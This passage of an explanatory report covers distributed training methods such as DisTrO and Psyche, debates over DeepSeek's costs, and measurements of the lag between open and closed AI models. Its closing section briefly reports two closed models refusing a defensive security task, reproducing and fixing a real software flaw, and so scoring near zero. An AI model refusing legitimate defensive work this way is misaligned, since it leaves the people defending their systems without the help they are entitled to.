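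4. It subtracts some or all of what it sent from its own momentum: M ← M − α × DCT⁻¹(Q), with α between 0 and 1.
5. It averages everyone's components, reverses the transform and updates the parameters.

The subtraction in step 4 lets the method leave so much unsent. Whatever a machine doesn't send stays in its momentum and builds up until it is large enough to send. When Peng and colleagues left out the subtraction, the machines kept sending the same components and the model learned less well.

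With k = 8, each machine sends 8 of the 4,096 numbers in each block, plus their positions. In a test on a model with about 300 million parameters, this cut the data sent per step from 637 MB to 7.5 MB, a factor of 85, with no loss of accuracy. At about a billion parameters, a more cautious setting cut it by a factor of 44.

The better-known figure is much larger. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in training a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 32 H100s, the data each GPU received per step fell 857-fold, from 74.4 GB to 86.8 MB. A home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second would take 16.5 hours to send 74.4 GB and about 70 seconds to send 86.8 MB. Over the run's 25,000 steps, that adds up to 47 years and 20 days respectively. If a central server passed the updates on, each machine would upload only 2.8 MB per step, which would take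 just over two seconds.

The 857-fold figure overstates DisTrO's saving over usual practice, though. It is based on each GPU receiving a complete 2.4 GB gradient from each of the other 31, or 74.4 GB in total. Real clusters usually add the gradients together as they pass them along, so each GPU receives only about 4.8 GB. Compared with that, DisTrO's saving is about 55-fold, which would still cut an hour of data transfer per step to about a minute.

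None of this reduces the amount of computation needed. Both 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on 105 billion tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP however the machines communicate. The DisTrO run reached a slightly better result but took 19.8 hours, compared with 17.1 for the other run. DisTrO lets developers use chips that are far apart, but someone still has to supply enough of them.

### Psyche and the Consilience run

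Psyche is Nous's attempt to find those chips. A program on the Solana blockchain keeps the list of participants and assigns them training data, and the machines send their updates directly to one another. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes two further improvements. Machines start the next step while the last step's updates are still arriving, and they send only the sign of each wave component, which shrinks the updates by another factor of three. Checking strangers' work was harder because two honest machines can get slightly different results from the same data, so a check loose enough to accept all honest work also lets an attacker nudge the model. Nous called practical verification an open problem and at first admitted only approved participants.

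Psyche's first big run, in 2025, was Consilience, a dense model with 40 billion parameters. Nous planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens, which would have taken about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 took. Each participant needed enough memory for the whole model, which in practice meant a server with eight data-centre GPUs. Nous's earlier test, with a 15-billion-parameter model, had also used machines from companies such as Oracle and Lambda rather than from hobbyists.

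The run stopped far short of its target. Psyche Foundation, which publishes the checkpoints, last updated Consilience in mid-August 2025. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) lists the published checkpoint at 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the target. In the paper's tests, the checkpoint scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, which is about what guessing would get. Meta's LLaMA-2 7B scored 41.7% with less than a third as much training compute. Lidin and colleagues were building a rival model, and a checkpoint from so early in a planned run probably understates what the training recipe could do. Nous had also deliberately avoided data chosen to raise benchmark scores. Even so, a model that scores at chance on MMLU is weak evidence that internet training can produce a competitive one.

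Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presented the end of the run as a move "from provability to performance". Nous then trained 4-billion-parameter models to compare data mixtures, and later post-trained Hermes 4.3 twice, once centrally and once on 24 Psyche nodes. It reports that the Psyche version scored higher. This is better evidence for DisTrO than Consilience was, but it covers only post-training. ByteDance had already paid for the more expensive pretraining.

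### How much compute the internet has supplied

Other groups have since got further with pretraining. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under half of Olmo 3's total. Its machines trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged compressed updates in only 70 seconds. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above LLaMA-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Anyone could join, but each participant needed eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which cost about $50 an hour according to Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, a post from a competing project. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each update.

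The startup Pluralis got closer to the original vision of home computers training a model together. It divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages, so each machine had to hold only one in memory. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained the model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, at 63% of the efficiency of a centralised H100 system. The training took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which roughly twenty H100s could have done in the same time.

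Avraham and colleagues also want to prevent anyone from extracting the complete weights, so that the contributors keep the model's value and have a reason to take part. This might attract more chips, but the model would not be open-weight because nobody could download it.

Epoch AI independently estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. It thinks much larger runs are technically feasible. The compute used in internet runs has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because somebody has to provide the hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days,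 which Epoch AI compares to the previous generation of frontier models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3. A network as valuable as Bitcoin's could supply much more compute, but Bitcoin pays its contributors. Epoch AI concludes that internet projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

Reinforcement learning may suit scattered chips better. Much of the computation goes into generating attempts at problems, and each machine can do that separately, even if its copy of the model is a few updates old. The startup Prime Intellect used over 800 nodes this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing Qwen model.

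### The case for putting the chips in one place

Some of the strongest objections to spreading compute come from supporters of open models. In August 2025 Lambert launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), a campaign for the United States to regain the lead in open models from China. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* called for at least one American lab with 10,000 or more leading GPUs devoted to training open models. The ATOM Project later changed this to "multiple labs". At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ai2 used to price Olmo 3, running 10,000 GPUs for a year would cost about $175 million, nearly six times the average annual budget of Ai2's government-backed programme.

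Lambert argues that a lab needs to keep testing ideas during a large training run, and that doing both takes about 10,000 GPUs. Dividing the same money among many small projects would leave none of them with enough. He therefore thinks national schemes that give many researchers a little compute are useful but won't produce leading models. He does want several large centres, so that the effort survives if one fails and the labs can learn from each other.

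This is not quite an argument against Psyche or Pluralis, which try to combine small contributions into one training run. But the experiments also need compute, and these networks have so far struggled to gather enough for one competitive model. The campaign's signatories include Delangue of Hugging Face, Ai2's then chief executive Ali Farhadi, and Dylan Patel, whose firm had mocked the GPU-poor two years earlier. Vincent Weisser, who heads Prime Intellect, also signed. His company had trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet but ran the larger post-training for INTELLECT-3 on centralised hardware.

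## LeCun's claim about DeepSeek and the gap measured since

DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, reasoned almost as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek said the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, cost only about $6 million. Within days, Nvidia's shares had fallen about 17%. In a LinkedIn post reprinted in Capacity's *Meta’s AI chief*, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, told those who saw China overtaking the United States that the correct reading was "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones."

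### LeCun's argument

LeCun's short post leaves part of his reasoning implicit. DeepSeek had matched the best closed models by adding new ideas to work that others had published, such as Meta's Llama models and PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build neural networks. DeepSeek then published its own work, so others could build on that too. If open developers can keep building on each other's work, they should eventually pass companies that work alone, and LeCun thought this was already happening.

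R1 had not quite matched the best closed models, though. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it was 130 days behind at release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been only 71 days behind at its release six months earlier. DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025 scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, still a point below the score of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. By May, OpenAI's o3 had reached 144.

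The point about shared work is true, but closed labs can use that work too, as OpenAI does with PyTorch. Delangue's version has the same weakness.

Meta's own models soon became awkward for LeCun's claim. Its next open model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133.5 on the same index in April 2025, eleven days before OpenAI released o3. A year later, after LeCun had left, Meta offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own service. Epoch AI scored it at 155, against 152 for Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 from the same month. Meta now has an open version, Muse Spark Open, which was level with the preview of Mistral Large 4 in October, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026).

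### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei's reply, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, gave the most careful argument that V3 was less surprising than it looked, although Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and wrote the reply mainly to defend American limits on chip exports to China.

DeepSeek's technical report arrives at the $6 million by multiplying about 2.8 million GPU-hours by a rental price of $2. Amodei accepted the number but not the comparison with the billions that American companies spend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he wrote, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He also guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, as methods and hardware improve. V3 came roughly a year after the American models it resembled, and he judged it about twofold weaker, meaning that an American lab could have matched it with half the compute. The normal saving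 would therefore be:

4 (a year of falling costs) × 2 (a weaker model) = 8

So DeepSeek could have trained V3 for an eighth of the cost and still only been on trend.

Amodei described V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older. *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a post on Hugging Face's community blog, raised a good objection. Anthropic had released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and the October version was the one that was clearly better at coding.

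The comparison depends heavily on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 2.7 × 10²⁵, eight times as much. V3 scored 132.3 on Epoch's index, between the June Sonnet at 130.0 and the October one at 133.6. Amodei's arithmetic works well if V3 is compared with the October version, but V3 was slightly better than the June version, so that comparison needs no allowance for V3 being weaker. By Amodei's dates, the two training runs were about eight or nine months apart, enough for costs to fall a little under threefold. An eightfold saving would then be about three times what the trend would give.

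This check is rough, because Anthropic has never published Sonnet's compute and an average over many tests can hide a large difference in coding. It suggests that DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend, but by far less than the several-hundredfold that comparing $6 million with billions implies.

Amodei's other objection was that the $6 million covered only one training run. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America also called the figure misleading because it left out research, experiments and data. Amodei cited a report, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many. A fleet that size could have repeated V3's final run in two or three days, which would have left plenty of time for experiments. Owning that many chips would also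 have made DeepSeek one of the GPU-rich by SemiAnalysis's 2023 definition. R1 was therefore poor evidence about labs the size of Ai2 or Nous, although it was good evidence about open models.

### Did the moment pass?

Training models to reason by reinforcement learning was new, and every company was still spending little on it, so raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains. Amodei called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could make good reasoning models, and he expected it to end quickly as spending rose into the hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

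A year later, in January 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI scored at 148, two points below OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi took about an eleventh as much compute as training GPT-5, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Lambert, the former Ai2 researcher, expects closed labs to pull ahead, but in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) he called it surprising that they hadn't already, given how much more compute they had.

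The Hugging Face post had forecast the opposite, that Chinese open models might soon take the lead. That hadn't happened either by late October 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI had all of the top five models on the main index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models.

### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the number of months since a closed model first reached the level of the best open one. They differ in which tests they use and which models they compare.

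Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale and averages the lag over several months. Raschka uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which also puts old and new models on one scale. He counts back from the day an open model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and use a different set of tests for each. They measure how long open developers took to match the first leading closed model of each era. Meta did not pass GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI first sold it to developers. The gaps in the reasoning and agent eras were much shorter.

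| Measurement | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, reasoning era | September 2024 to May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent era | November 2025 to June 2026 | 4.8 or 6 months |
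| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka, Amazon's Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues give two catch-up times for the agent era because they tested two closed models. Moonshot took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and Zhipu AI took 6 months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues say that the catch-up time halves with each era, but if the GPT-5.2 figure is used, the latest drop is from 8.5 months to 6, which is well short of half.

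### Why the trends disagree

Whether the lag appears to be shrinking or growing depends largely on where the trend starts. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on an older Artificial Analysis index, shows the lag peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 and then shrinking to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. Across a different set of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than four weeks apart. V3 was an ordinary model that came out after OpenAI had moved on to reasoning, and R1 was DeepSeek's response, so a trend measured from V3 starts with a larger lag than one measured from R1.

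Cloutier and colleagues measure the time taken to match a particular older model, so their figures can also shrink while the leaders stay just as far ahead. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in this era, compared with every 213 days in the first.

The lag also grows by a day each day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

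The measured gap probably depends most on the choice of tests. The best open models of early 2026 were about four to six months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test. Lambert thinks Chinese open labs pay slightly more attention to benchmark scores than American closed labs do, partly because they need good scores to attract investors and users.

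In October 2026, on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, with 60% of it based on private questions or secret answers. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but Kimi fell to 46. Le Fil IA counted twelve open models that lost between 12 and 16 points.

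Secrecy may not explain all of this, because the new index also covers different subjects. Kimi beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test that was also in the old index. On a new test of scientific work, it scored 34%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Kimi's training may have focused too narrowly on familiar tests, or the model may be worse at science. Because the index changed both the secrecy and the subjects of its tests, its results can't separate these explanations.

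### What a few months are worth

A lag in months means more when models are improving quickly. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimated in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate:

ratio of time horizons = 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

A 4-month lag corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 in task length, and a 9-month lag to a factor of about 5.7. If the best closed model could handle 20-hour tasks, open models would manage tasks of about 9 hours with a 4-month lag and about 3.5 hours with a 9-month lag.

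Mozilla got a smaller ratio of 1.74 from a lag of 4.4 months because it assumed that closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months. With METR's newer rate, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3. Open models can therefore stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in what they can do. Mozilla also found that open models' horizons doubled every 3.9 months, faster than closed models' horizons, but METR's newer rate for the frontier is slightly faster than that.

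These figures also leave out models that companies have finished but not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that Anthropic may have had the model behind Claude Fable 5 for 114 days before releasing it. Adding those 114 days to a public lag of three months gives almost seven months. Open labs hold models back too, so the real difference is probably a little smaller. Moonshot, for example, sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights.

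### Where the small labs stand

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). That is about twice as many active parameters as Mistral Large 4 has. On Artificial Analysis's new index, the models compare as follows:

| Model | Developer | Access | Score |
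|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Open-weight | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | Open-weight | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open-weight | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Open-weight | 26 |

The scores date from late October, except for Large 4's. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) gives that score for the version Mistral released at the end of that month. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which leads Kimi by 368 to 337 on the separate Progress Index.

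Mistral's model was the best Western open-weight model at its release, but it is 20 points behind Kimi and 10 behind Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model. Mistral is much further behind the frontier than the best open models are.

Artificial Analysis's announcement gives no scores for Olmo or Hermes, so their position is harder to judge. Olmo 3.1 Think scored nearly five points lower on GPQA, one of its weaker tests, than the Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 almost a year earlier. Lambert, who helped build Olmo, wrote in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that among small models, Olmo, Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi were all "major steps down in quality" from Qwen. Hermes 4.3 is only slightly larger than Olmo. There is little reason to expect either Olmo or Hermes to come near Large 4 on this index.

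### Are open models good enough?

An open model that is months behind can still be the sensible choice, usually because of its price, but the best open model is not always cheaper than its closed rivals. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison notes that this is half the price of Opus 5.5, but it is the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored nine points higher than Kimi on the new index. Mistral charges much less for Large 4, at $0.70 and $2.10. Low prices can also rise, as they did in August when DeepSeek raised its charge for output tokens 2.3- to 4.6-fold.

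Lambert sees the largest savings in small models that do one repetitive task. He thinks they could be 10 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the best closed models, and that too few developers are building them.

Developers use open models heavily. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights. Seven of the eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. Only 17% of developers complained that open models performed too poorly, while 27% mentioned the cost of infrastructure or compute.

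Good benchmark scores don't settle whether a model can compete. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, yet SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They credited Anthropic's better tools, but also thought benchmarks were an imperfect guide to real work. They wrote that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, but considered Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

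Lambert's bets for 2026 divide the market in a similar way. He expects closed models to win where a user keeps bringing new problems, because they are more robust than open models with the same scores and their owners can learn from how customers use them. He expects open models to gain in repetitive automation. He also predicted that Chinese open labs would begin to have trouble raising money as early as the end of 2026, and that this would affect their models three to nine months later.

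Some customers care more about control. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. The model scored 82% on a security test in which models reproduce and then fix a real software flaw. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so their scores reflect their rules more than their skill, but a company defending its own systems may not care whether a model refused or lacked the skill. Control over Large 4 is also limited, since any company that wants to offer it as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral.

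Open weights can also help a developer that doesn't have enough chips to serve its own users. In the week of the DeepSeek panic, LeCun pointed out that much of the industry's spending went to running AI services rather than training models. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers in July 2026, three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its compute. Moonshot planned to release the weights a week later so that companies with spare chips could run the model instead.
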